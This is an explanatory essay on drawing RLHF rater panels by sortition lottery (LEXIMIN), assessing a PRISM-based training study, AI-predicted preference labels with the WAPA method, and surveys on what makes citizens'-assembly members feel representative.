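Developers can bring the public into a model's training through written rules, or by changing whose preferences they train on. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a public question, face the same difficulty as developers, because the people who volunteer are not typical of the public. They therefore hold a lottery among the volunteers, subject to quotas. In *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, first released in February 2026, Sana, Wu and Wells applied such a lottery to the raters in PRISM and trained models on the result.

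### How LEXIMIN draws a panel

Assembly organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, and 2% to 5% agree to take part. From these volunteers, an algorithm selects a panel that meets quotas on attributes such as age, gender and education. Older algorithms added people one at a time, in a way meant to avoid breaking a quota later. They could find valid panels, which is a hard computational problem, but they did not control how likely each volunteer was to be selected.

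In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) examined ten real assemblies. The researchers used an algorithm they call LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation had relied on until then. In nine assemblies, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but the least likely volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. Volunteers with such low chances tended to have many attributes that were over-represented in the pool.

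Their replacement, LEXIMIN, picks the lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest probability, and so on. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest inclusion probability rose to 2.6%.

Suppose a pool contains eight graduates and two non-graduates, and the quotas require a panel of four with two from each group. Both non-graduates must be on every panel, so their inclusion probability is 1. The eight graduates share two places, so their average probability is 2/8 = 0.25. If one graduate had a higher probability, another would have a lower one, so LEXIMIN gives each of them exactly 0.25.

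The second step matters when different groups face different limits. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, a panel of three must have one older and two younger members, with at least one man and one woman. The pool has two older and three younger people. Only one older person can be chosen, so the lowest probability of selection can't exceed 1/2. LEXIMIN gives each older person a probability of 1/2, then gives each younger person 2/3. LEGACY gave one of the older people only 1/3.

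LEXIMIN can also make a selection easier to check. The organisers of an assembly in Michigan converted LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. Volunteers could count how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. A developer could let raters and outsiders check its selection in the same way.

LEXIMIN lets people improve their chances of selection by lying about themselves. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces this to the way LEXIMIN raises low probabilities without regard for high ones. If one of the eight graduates poses as a non-graduate, three people share the two places for non-graduates. The impostor's chance rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the two real non-graduates' chances each fall from 1 to 0.67. PRISM's raters had no reason to lie for this purpose, because they filled in their profiles before anyone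 proposed a lottery, but raters who knew that a place on the panel meant paid work would have one.

### The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel

Sana, Wu and Wells used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' preferences. For the Soft Panel, they kept every rater and weighted each by their inclusion probability. In the ten-person example, the Hard Panel uses four people's judgements, while the Soft Panel uses all ten and counts each non-graduate four times as much as each graduate.

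With a single attribute and exact quotas, the Soft Panel is the same as post-stratification. Its formula gives weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for graduates and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the others, again a ratio of one to four. The lottery becomes useful when many quotas overlap, because it turns them all into one weight per person. As usual, unequal weights still reduce precision, and the effective sample size here is 4² / (8 × 0.25² + 2 × 1²) = 6.4 people out of ten.

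To see how the two schemes are related, let θ stand for the model's parameters and Nᵢ for the number of comparisons that rater i supplied. Each comparison has a DPO loss, which is lower the more the model favours the response that the rater preferred. The rater's average loss is

Lᵢ(θ) = (sum of the losses on rater i's comparisons) / Nᵢ

Because of the division by Nᵢ, raters who did more comparisons don't count for more. If S is the panel, k its size and πᵢ the inclusion probability of rater i, the two quantities that training tries to minimise are

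Hard(θ, S) = (1/k) × (sum of Lᵢ(θ) over the members of S)

Soft(θ) = (sum of πᵢLᵢ(θ) over everyone in the pool) / (sum of πᵢ over everyone in the pool)

The Soft objective equals the average of the Hard objective over all the panels that the lottery might produce. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if rater i is on the panel and 0 if not. The Hard objective is then (1/k) × (sum of XᵢLᵢ(θ) over everyone in the pool).
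2. Over many draws, Xᵢ averages πᵢ, and Lᵢ(θ) doesn't depend on the draw. The Hard objective therefore averages (1/k) × (sum of πᵢLᵢ(θ)).
3. Every panel has k members, so the Xᵢ always add up to k, and so do their averages, the πᵢ. Replacing k with the sum of the πᵢ gives the Soft objective.

For example, if a model has a loss of 0.6 on every graduate and 0.8 on every non-graduate, both objectives equal 0.7. The unweighted average loss over the whole pool would be 0.64, because graduates make up 80% of it.

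The proof compares the objectives for one fixed model, whereas training fits the model to its data. A model trained on one panel can adapt to that panel's quirks, which differ from panel to panel. If this were the only difference between the two schemes, the Hard Panel should usually do about as well as the Soft Panel or slightly worse, since it has the same target but less information.

### The test on PRISM

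The researchers drew a panel of 145 from a pool of 1,394 PRISM raters, using quotas on seven attributes to match US adults. The panel's make-up was within 4.4 percentage points of every target. They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For comparison, they also trained models on the whole pool without weighting the raters, and on PRISM's rebalanced US sample of 230 people.

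To score the models, they used the 75 principles of the public constitution that Anthropic created with about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order. Each model's score in the table is its average over the 15,000 rankings, with four points for first place and none for last.

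| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score, 1 billion | Score, 3 billion | Score, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| Rebalanced US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

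At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the whole-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons (interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0% (50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard Panel model also beat the model trained on the rebalanced US sample in 57.6% of comparisons.

The researchers report that the panels' advantage grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over the whole pool doubled, from 0.038 points to 0.076. But the Hard Panel's lead rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53, so the trend depends on which models one compares. The largest model was also from an earlier Llama release than the other two.

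### Why the gains differed so much

Weighting the whole pool to match the population produced a small gain. Training on one panel with the same target produced a gain several times larger, so something other than representation probably contributed. The number of comparisons may have mattered, since at all three sizes the model trained on the fewest ranked first, the model with the next fewest ranked second, and the two that used all 57,750 ranked third and fourth.

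One possible explanation is repetition. The researchers gave every model 3,538 updates, which amounted to two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's, which is a tenth of the size. To isolate the effect of the preference data, they started from models without any chat training, which are less fluent in conversation. Training such a model repeatedly on a small set of good answers might teach it to answer questions more clearly, regardless of who chose the answers.

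The researchers also tested whether the gain arose because training on smaller datasets had changed the models more. The Hard Panel model's parameters had moved about 15% further from their starting point than the whole-pool model's. The researchers retrained the Hard Panel model with 2,200 updates and the US-sample model with 2,100, which reduced their total change to about the level of the other two models. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel model's lead over the whole-pool model fell only from 0.53 points to 0.50, so the size of the change explains little of the gain. In the original runs, the US-sample model's parameters had moved even further than the Hard Panel model's, but it scored lower.

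But this check doesn't rule out repetition, because even with 2,200 updates, training went through the panel's comparisons about 12 times. Two models can also move equally far from their starting point in different directions, one towards the public's values and the other towards more fluent answers.

Weighting may have limited the Soft Panel's performance. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares two ways of correcting a skewed dataset. Reweighting multiplies the loss for people from under-represented groups, as the Soft Panel does. Resampling selects those people more often and gives each selection equal weight, as Eckman and colleagues did when they copied labels from under-represented groups. Both methods adjust the model by the same amount on average, but developers train on small random batches,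 and reweighting makes the adjustments vary more from batch to batch.

If a group has a population share a and a sample share f, the average squared adjustment from that group is proportional to

a under resampling, and a²/f under reweighting

In one of their examples, a group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample. This term is 0.6 with resampling and 0.36/0.1 = 3.6 with reweighting, which is six times larger. Most batches contain few members of the group, and the occasional batch with several causes a large jump. In their simulations, reweighted training drifted from the best solution to a worse one, while resampled training stayed close to the best. The simulations used one-parameter problems with a severe imbalance, so they show only that this can happen. The Hard Panel avoids the problem because it gives all its members equal weight.

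The trained Soft Panel also differed slightly from the one in the proof. The researchers divided the loss by the total weight in each batch, not in the whole dataset. With one comparison per batch, the weight would cancel out and training would be unweighted. The reported numbers imply batches of about 32 comparisons, so the distortion was probably small, unless the software did the division on smaller pieces of each batch. Any distortion would have made the Soft Panel more like the unweighted pool.

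Even the Soft Panel's two-point gain may not be due to demographics. Both panel schemes weighted each rater equally before applying any quotas, whereas the whole-pool training apparently weighted each comparison equally, so the gain could come partly from reducing the influence of the raters who made the most comparisons. Longer answers also won 53.7% of all the comparisons between models, a bias too weak to explain the Hard Panel's result but larger than the Soft Panel's advantage.

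Other research shows that a small part of a preference dataset can be enough for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that returns diminish once training uses more than 10% to 15% of a dataset. The Hard Panel used 9.9% of PRISM's comparisons. However, the 2025 researchers picked comparisons for their difficulty, which a lottery among raters doesn't do.

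The later version of *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* added more panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second dataset. It describes the benefit of the lottery as "dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel became more competitive when selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. So the quality of the discarded data can matter, as well as how closely the remaining raters match the public.

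### A US panel with 56 people from the US

The Hard Panel matched US adults on the quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members (39%) were recorded as being in the United States. Another 27 were in the UK and the rest were elsewhere. The researchers kept the whole PRISM pool because it gave them more people to fill the quotas.

This makes representation a less convincing explanation. Americans wrote the constitution used for scoring, so a panel that represents Americans better should produce a better score. Yet the Hard Panel beat the rebalanced US sample, whose members had all taken part in PRISM's US study. Matching seven attributes might matter more than matching nationality, but the test can't show this because the two groups also differed in size, in how often training repeated their comparisons, and possibly in how it weighted each rater.

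One of the researchers' two other explanations for the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample is that LEXIMIN gives people with rare combinations of attributes a reasonable chance of selection. But in the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues checked pairs of attributes, LEXIMIN represented them no more accurately than LEGACY did, and some pairs were off by more than 15 percentage points. PRISM's US sample, by contrast, was meant to match combinations of age, gender and ethnicity directly.

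Their second explanation is that LEXIMIN gives similar people equal chances of selection, which limits the influence of any one rater's quirks. That is true of the lottery as a whole, but once the researchers have drawn a panel, each of its 145 members has a full share of the influence and everyone else has none.

The 75 principles aren't well suited to detecting better representation. People with different views can accept most of them, and some are so vague that any competent answer would satisfy them. If nearly everybody agrees with a principle, it should make little difference who trains the model. A better test would use questions on which demographic groups disagree and have members of those groups judge the answers.

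### How much equally valid panels can differ

The interval around 61.8% reflects chance variation in the questions but not in the choice of panel, so it would be just as narrow if the researchers had happened to draw an unusually good panel. To know whether the lottery helps, they would need to draw more panels and measure how much the result changes.

The ten-person example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that four of the eight graduates and one of the two non-graduates want blunt answers. With the Soft Panel's weights, these five people make up half of the total. Of the 28 ways to choose two graduates, six produce a panel in which three of the four members want blunt answers, six produce a panel in which only one does, and 16 produce an even split.

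Now suppose the lottery uses only four panels, each with a different pair of graduates who agree with each other. Every graduate still has a 0.25 probability of selection, every panel still meets the quotas, and the Soft Panel's weights are the same. But every panel is now split three to one, two in favour of blunt answers and two against. Inclusion probabilities alone therefore don't determine how much the panels vary.

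In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) criticise LEXIMIN and similar algorithms because the usual way of computing their lotteries produces only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be selected together and others hardly ever. Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance, as if the organisers drew people at random and started again whenever the result broke a quota. They made this work for 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries. A second version keeps the inclusion probabilities the organisers specify and makes the panels as varied as possible, so a developer could use it with LEXIMIN's probabilities and leave the Soft Panel's weights unchanged.

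They also removed one category, such as age, from the quotas and checked whether the panels still met its targets by chance. Their panels did so more often than those chosen by the usual method. For a fair number of the targets, the usual method had no chance of producing a panel that met them.

A larger panel reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. If half of the eligible people want blunt answers and the quotas are unrelated to that preference, the share of a 145-person panel who want them will usually be between 42% and 58%. Quotas narrow this range only if the attributes they use are correlated with the preference. In the simulations in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), how well panels matched the population's concerns varied about as much with demographic quotas as without them.

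*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) explains that the panel size needed to approximate the whole population's decision depends on the possible outcomes and on how people's preferences are structured. The outcome of training a language model is much less clear-cut than that of a vote for or against a law, so it is hard to say in advance whether 145 people are enough.

*Jury Learning* (2022) measures this kind of variation in a simpler system, a classifier that predicts how each person in a dataset would label a comment. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system then draws many juries that fit, since a single jury's verdict would not show the developer how close the decision was. It can report, for example, that 85% of the juries would call the comment toxic and 15% would not.

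When jurors are diverse, the results can vary a great deal even between juries with the same make-up. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, drew 200 juries of 30 simulated people to choose between an AI's possible answers to moral questions. When all the jurors had 16th-century values, the same answer about marriage won in at least 95% of the draws. When the jurors came equally from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the most frequent winner under one voting rule won in only 41% of the draws. Freedman specified the values of each century by hand, so these percentages don't show how much verdicts would vary among PRISM's raters.

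### An experiment that would separate the causes

The researchers could separate representation from the other causes by training on many panels, with controls that differ in one respect at a time.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Many quota panels of 145 against many random panels of 145 from the same pool | The effect of the quotas |
| Random panels of 145 against the whole pool, with equal weight per rater in both | The effect of a small, repeated dataset |
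| The whole pool, with raters resampled by inclusion probability, against the Soft Panel | The effect of large weights during training |
| The same panel, trained several times with the data in a different order | Variation from training alone |

In the first test, all the models should have the same number of comparisons and updates. If representation explains the Hard Panel's success, the quota panels should beat the random ones on average, and deliberately skewed panels should do worse than both. If repetition explains it, random panels should beat the whole pool by about as much as quota panels do. If the weights are the problem, resampling should bring the whole pool's results close to the Hard Panel's without excluding anyone.

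The number of panels needed depends on how much results vary between panels. If the win rate against the whole-pool model had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from one panel to the next, a single panel of each kind would leave a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between them, nearly as large as the Hard Panel's lead over an even split. With 30 panels of each kind, the margin would fall to about 2 points. That means training 60 models, but they are small, and the researchers trained theirs on a single GPU.

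## Choosing whom to ask when AI supplies most of the labels

A developer that chooses its raters by lottery still has to pay them for every comparison. To save money, it can give a language model a profile of each rater and have the model predict which of two responses that rater would prefer. The developer then asks the raters themselves to judge only some of the comparisons.

This excludes people in a way that no check on recruitment would reveal. Suppose a devout woman is on the panel, the model predicts with 95% confidence that she would choose a secular reply to a question about grief, and nobody asks her. If the prediction is wrong, the dataset records the opposite of her view under her name, and she still counts toward the quota for religious women.

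The harm is harder to tolerate because such errors don't fall on everyone equally. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI "twins", models that use extensive data about a real person to answer questions as that person. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared twins with people on a questionnaire about distrust of the health care system. The twins' answers clustered more tightly and included fewer extreme ones, so someone who deeply distrusts the system could easily appear only mildly wary in such data.

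Twins are more accurate when they are built from more information about a person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Their normalised accuracy on a general social survey was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographics alone. But a developer that has interviewed someone for two hours has already included them to a considerable degree, and everyone else is represented by the less accurate twins.

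### Simulated users beside the people they imitate

*PRISM-X*, the follow-up to PRISM, makes the most direct comparison of simulated and real raters. Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment again with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, values and written wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations with four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

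On average, the simulation worked well. Model strengths estimated from the simulated rankings correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. Four models are very few for a correlation, though, and the version with real conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

Predictions for individual people were much worse. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model in 40.1% of trials when it read the real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulation therefore closed about a third of the gap between guessing and human consistency in the first version and a sixth in the second.

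A simulator that gave everyone the average person's taste would produce this pattern, because it would rank the models correctly overall but be wrong about everyone whose taste differed.

GPT-4o also favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Human participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues point to more advanced ways of simulating people than a written profile, so these figures don't show how good simulation can get.

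### Scoring how well the data represent each person

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a way to decide which questions people should answer when a model answers the rest.

Each person has M comparisons between two responses, A and B. Let Y be 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if they prefer B, and let p̂ be the model's predicted chance that they prefer A. The error on a comparison is (p̂ − Y)², known as the Brier loss. A prediction of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the person prefers A and 0.64 if they prefer B. Once the person has answered, the error is zero. The supervision utility of person i measures how accurately the training data represent them:

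Uᵢ = 1 − (sum of the expected errors on the comparisons that person i has not answered) / M

A utility of 1 means only that the data contain no errors about the person, who may still be unhappy with the trained model.

The developer can't calculate this before asking, because it doesn't know Y. Ding and colleagues therefore use several larger models as a stand-in for the truth. If μ is the average of those models' predictions, the estimated error is

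s = μ(1 − p̂)² + (1 − μ)p̂² = (p̂ − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The right-hand version shows that a question is worth asking when the models' predictions differ from the original prediction or are themselves uncertain. If p̂ is 0.8, the estimated error is 0.46 when μ is 0.3 and 0.16 when μ is also 0.8.

The method can miss an error that all the models share. If every model assigns a 95% probability to the devout woman wanting the secular reply, the estimated error is about 0.05, but the true error is 0.90. The method would rate her as well represented and give her question low priority.

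### Weighing one person's gain against another's

WAPA combines the utilities into one welfare score:

J = sum over everyone of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ, for ρ ≤ 1 and ρ ≠ 0

At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power. This is the isoelastic family from the consensus statements, where ρ = 1 gives the utilitarian rule and very negative values approach the Rawlsian one. The constant ε is a small positive shift, and wᵢ is the priority the developer gives person i. In the experiments, members of a chosen "target" group had γ times the weight of everyone else.

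The welfare gained by asking person i one more question is approximately

(s / M) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1)

With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the last factor is 1.1⁻⁶ for someone at utility 0.6 and 1.4⁻⁶ for someone at 0.9. An equal improvement therefore counts (1.4/1.1)⁶, or about 4.25, times as much for the person whom the data represent less accurately.

The algorithm then chooses the questions one at a time:

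1. For every comparison not yet on the list, estimate how much welfare would rise if the person answered it.
2. Add the comparison with the largest rise to the list.
3. Update that person's estimated utility and repeat until the budget runs out.

Ding and colleagues prove that taking the best next step each time gives the highest possible estimated welfare here, although this approach often leads to a poor overall result in other problems. Each further question to the same person is worth no more than the one before, because the largest errors come first and the person's utility rises. The largest gains are therefore always available. The proof covers only estimated welfare, so it does not rule out errors that the models share.

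The algorithm also finishes the list before anyone answers, so a person whose first ten answers all contradict the predictions gets no extra questions.

### Why the best average can leave someone below a minimum

Suppose Ana and Ben each have four comparisons and the developer can ask only two questions. The expected error is 0.4 on each of Ana's comparisons. Ben's expected errors are 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0.

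| Questions | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Both to Ben | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One to each | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Both to Ana | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Asking Ana and Ben one question each would bring both to at least 0.7. Maximising the average sends both questions to Ben and leaves Ana at 0.6, even though she was worse represented than Ben at the start. Her errors are spread over many comparisons, so no single question to her looks valuable.

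With ρ = −5 and equal weights, the algorithm splits the questions between Ben and Ana. If we leave out the factors they share, Ben's largest error has a priority of 0.9 × 1.15⁻⁶ = 0.39 and Ana's has a priority of 0.4 × 1.1⁻⁶ = 0.23, so Ben gets the first question. His utility then rises to 0.875, which reduces the priority of his next error to 0.5 × 1.375⁻⁶ = 0.07, so Ana gets the second question.

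Ding and colleagues use an even smaller case to prove that maximising the average can violate an achievable minimum. Two people have one comparison each, with starting utilities of, say, 0.6 and 0.3, and there is money for one question. Suppose the first person's required minimum is 1 and the second's is 0.3. Asking the first person raises their utility to 1 and meets both minimums, for an average of 0.65. Asking the second gives a higher average, 0.8, but leaves the first at 0.6. The person who misses their minimum started out better represented, so the theorem does not show that maximising the average always neglects the worst-off.

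They also prove that if some way of spending the budget meets every group's minimum, there are priority weights under which at least one best solution meets them all, even with ρ = 1. In the example, any weight for Ana between 1.25 and 2.25 times Ben's gives them one question each. But the right weights depend on the errors, and doubling one target group's weight won't satisfy every possible set of minimums.

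### Training on the preferences of invented people

Ding and colleagues ran their training tests only on Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas whose preferences a model had generated. To "ask" a persona, their method looked up the label the model had generated. The Africa collection contains 77 such personas, and no African answered any of the questions.

Each persona in that collection had 612 comparisons. The researchers had labels for 20% of all comparisons, or about 122 per persona on average, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, predicted the rest. The researchers used three larger models to estimate its errors. The target group was a random tenth of the personas, with γ = 2 and ρ = −5. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the mixed labels by DPO and tested how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons, for both the same personas and new ones.

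They compared each method with a model trained entirely on predicted labels and one trained entirely on the dataset's own labels. Across four collections, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between those two models. The best rival method recovered 50% to 59%, choosing the comparisons on which the small model was least certain recovered 40% to 49%, and random choice recovered roughly 36% to 43%.

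The gap was small. With utility multiplied by 100, the model trained on predictions scored about 83 and the one trained on fully labelled data about 85, so recovering most of the gap meant gaining between one and two points. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two of the collections, the gap was more than six points, and WAPA's gain of about two points recovered only 28% to 33% of it. The share of the gap recovered therefore depends heavily on the model.

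Careful selection also matters less when the predictions are better. Before training, WAPA's labels were about 4.6 points more accurate than those from random questioning. That advantage shrank to about 1.5 points when the personas were asked the same questions but the average of the three larger models supplied the remaining labels.

Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' responses in 96 cases. They placed WAPA's responses about level with the fully labelled model's and ahead of those from random questioning. However, they were judging what would suit a fictional character, and where several people ranked the same case, they agreed on only 48% of pairs, no better than chance.

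### Real survey answers without a trained model

The researchers also used OpinionQA, which contains real Americans' answers to opinion surveys, to test only the selection of questions. They did not train a model on the results. The test covered 3,130 people in four regions, each with 30 questions.

The small model predicted these people's answers so badly that a developer would have represented them more accurately by treating every option as equally likely. The model's average utility was 42 to 44 out of 100. The questions had three to five options, and giving each option an equal chance would have scored between 60 and 67. Even after WAPA replaced a fifth of the predictions with real answers, the average was still below 60.

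WAPA still beat the other selection methods by about three points on average. In the survey, setting γ = 2 and ρ = −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, and lowered the average person's utility by about half a point or less. In the four main Roleplay collections, changing ρ alone raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

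The formula suggests why. The worst-predicted tenth of Roleplay personas started at about 77 and the average persona at about 82, so an improvement for the worst-predicted tenth counted only about 1.25 times as much. In the survey, the two groups started at about 24 and 43, so an improvement for the worst-predicted tenth counted nearly four times as much. Personas who are all about equally predictable are a poor test of a method for protecting people who are hard to predict.

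### Who sets the priorities

The developer chooses the target group and all three settings. Ding and colleagues describe a teaching assistant that puts extra weight on students who prefer guided questions to short answers. That use is sensible, but the same formula would let a company favour its highest-paying customers. A lottery's inclusion probabilities follow from published quotas, which outsiders can compare with a census, but they can't use a census to check whether γ should be 2.

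Even the shift ε is a choice about fairness. With ρ = −5, the person at 0.6 gets 4.25 times the priority of the person at 0.9 when ε is 0.5, 8.5 times when ε is 0.1, and 2.8 times when ε is 1. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that ε is part of the objective, not just a numerical safeguard, but few members of the public would think to ask about it.

Minimums would be easier to debate than weights, because people can argue about whether the data for every group should reach a utility of 0.85 without knowing what ρ means. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist whenever the budget is large enough to meet the minimums. But the developer would still rely on estimated utilities, and someone would still have to define the groups.

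Giving a group more weight may also fail to help it. With ρ = 1, doubling the target group's priority sent more than a third of the questions to that group, which made up a tenth of the personas, and made its labels 9 to 10 points more accurate. After training, in the two collections where the researchers checked, predictions for the group were 0.1 points worse. That difference could be chance, but there was clearly no benefit to match the extra questions. A developer that promises priority to a group should therefore report how well the finished model works for that group.

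### Whether a predicted preference counts as participation

The best argument for counting predictions is that people have limited time. Few would answer 612 questions, but if a model predicts someone's views well, that person may get a chatbot that suits them after answering a handful. Survey researchers also fill in missing answers statistically, and few people object.

A person who takes part can refuse, object to the question or bring up something that isn't in their profile. In PRISM-X, real participants talked about abortion, Israel and Palestine, and UK immigration. The simulated users avoided these subjects in favour of general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Replacing the participants with simulated users would have changed which topics came up, and comparing answers to a fixed list of questions would not have revealed the change.

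People also seem to care about being asked. PRISM-X participants rated ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. Methods based on their explicit judgements averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that inferred their preferences. The survey was about personal chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about rules or models that everyone shares.

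A predicted preference is therefore better described as evidence about a person than as participation by them. It may be good evidence, and using it may be fairer than ignoring the person altogether. But a dataset that covers 1,000 people but has their real answers to only a fifth of the questions should not be presented as 1,000 people's judgements. The developer should publish how many questions each person answered, since an average of 20% could include people who answered none.

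It could also ask everyone a few randomly chosen questions. If a model predicts each of ten answers with 95% confidence and that confidence is justified, the chance that the person contradicts four or more of the predictions is about 0.1%. Ten questions would therefore be enough to reveal seriously wrong predictions about someone like the devout woman, even when every model makes the same mistake.

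## Whether a selected group can speak for those left out

Even if a developer put every question to every member of its panel instead of using AI predictions, almost everyone the model affects would still be outside the panel. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, released in September 2026, reports two UK surveys on what makes a panel member a good representative of somebody outside. Shared politics and views on the topic mattered more than shared age, gender or ethnicity, the attributes that rater quotas usually cover.

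### Who people pick to represent them

The surveys were conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles whose features the researchers vary at random. In the first, 1,151 people made five choices for a general-purpose citizens' assembly and five for an assembly on climate change. Each time, they picked which of two candidates would better represent them. Every profile gave the candidate's gender, age group, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area. The general-purpose profiles added a political party, and the climate profiles added how concerned the candidate was about climate change. In the second survey, 576 people made ten choices for a climate assembly, from profiles that gave both party and concern about climate change.

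A candidate generally had a 50% chance of matching the respondent on any given attribute. Supporters of a small party therefore saw candidates from their own party as often as Labour supporters did. The researchers measured an attribute's importance by the difference it made to a candidate's chances, averaged over respondents:

penalty = (share of matching candidates chosen) − (share of non-matching candidates chosen)

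The table gives approximate penalties in percentage points. The penalties for party and climate concern are based on how accurately each alone predicted people's choices, and those for age and gender are averages of the study's subgroup results.

| Assembly | Party | Climate concern | Age group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 27 | not shown | 13 | 9 |
| Climate, concern shown | not shown | 29 | 11 | 7 |
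| Climate, both shown | 19 | 15 | 8 | 3 |

Demographics still mattered, and more to some people than to others. In the general-purpose task, the penalty for a different age group was 21 points among people under 30, and the penalty for a different gender was 12 points among women and 5 among men. But in the second survey, all seven demographic attributes together correctly predicted only 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding political party and climate concern raised the accuracy to 69%.

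The question's wording may have influenced the answers. It asked who would better represent the respondent "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns", and the word "concerns" could lead people to focus on climate concern. The respondents were also members of Prolific, and they judged individuals, not whole panels. A person can want a representative who shares their politics and still think a panel without disabled members is unfair. One respondent said that ethnicity, gender and disability should not decide who represented them, but that the assembly should include people from those groups.

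### What this means for rater quotas

The researchers also tested whether the usual quotas keep panels representative on an attribute that has no quota of its own. They treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four schemes, using LEXIMIN for the schemes with quotas. They compared each panel's mix of climate concern with the pool's. The error is the share of a panel's seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for its mix to match the pool's.

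| Quotas | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic attributes | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Selecting panel members by party did little to make panels representative of views on climate, even though party is moderately correlated with climate concern. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the least worried, and a panel of 40 has about six places for them. But 26 of the 172 Reform UK supporters in the pool were very concerned about the climate, so a panel could fill all six places from this untypical group.

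A developer that balances its raters on age, gender and ethnicity can't assume that they also match the public on religion, preference for blunt answers or trust in AI. Community Alignment's US raters, for example, leaned left despite demographic balancing. If a judgement is likely to depend on a particular attitude, the developer should measure that attitude.

The test has limited relevance to rater pools because it drew its panels from the pool it compared them with. A random panel could therefore be wrong only by chance, and chance error shrinks as panels grow. With 1,000 members drawn at random from a large pool, the average error would be about 2%. But a large rater pool can also be wrong because the people who join it are not typical. Quotas can correct some of that. A party quota adds Reform supporters to a site that has too few, and with them some of the missing climate sceptics,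 but it won't help if sceptics from every party avoid the site.

Quotas on attitudes are also harder to apply to raters than to an assembly. A climate assembly has one topic, whereas the same raters may judge answers about grief, tax and football, so no single attitude is relevant to every answer. Separate panels for the most contested subjects would be more practical than one panel balanced on every attitude.

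### The case for letting a small group decide

Better quotas make a panel more like the public, but political theorists have argued for decades about whether that entitles the panel to decide anything. They have mostly considered citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics.

The political scientist James Fishkin bases his defence of mini-publics on Deliberative Polling, a method he developed. Organisers recruit a random sample, give its members balanced information, have them discuss an issue in moderated groups, and poll them before and after. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so the method treats people as political equals. Fishkin argues that because the sample starts out resembling the population, its final views show what the public would think if it had the time and information.

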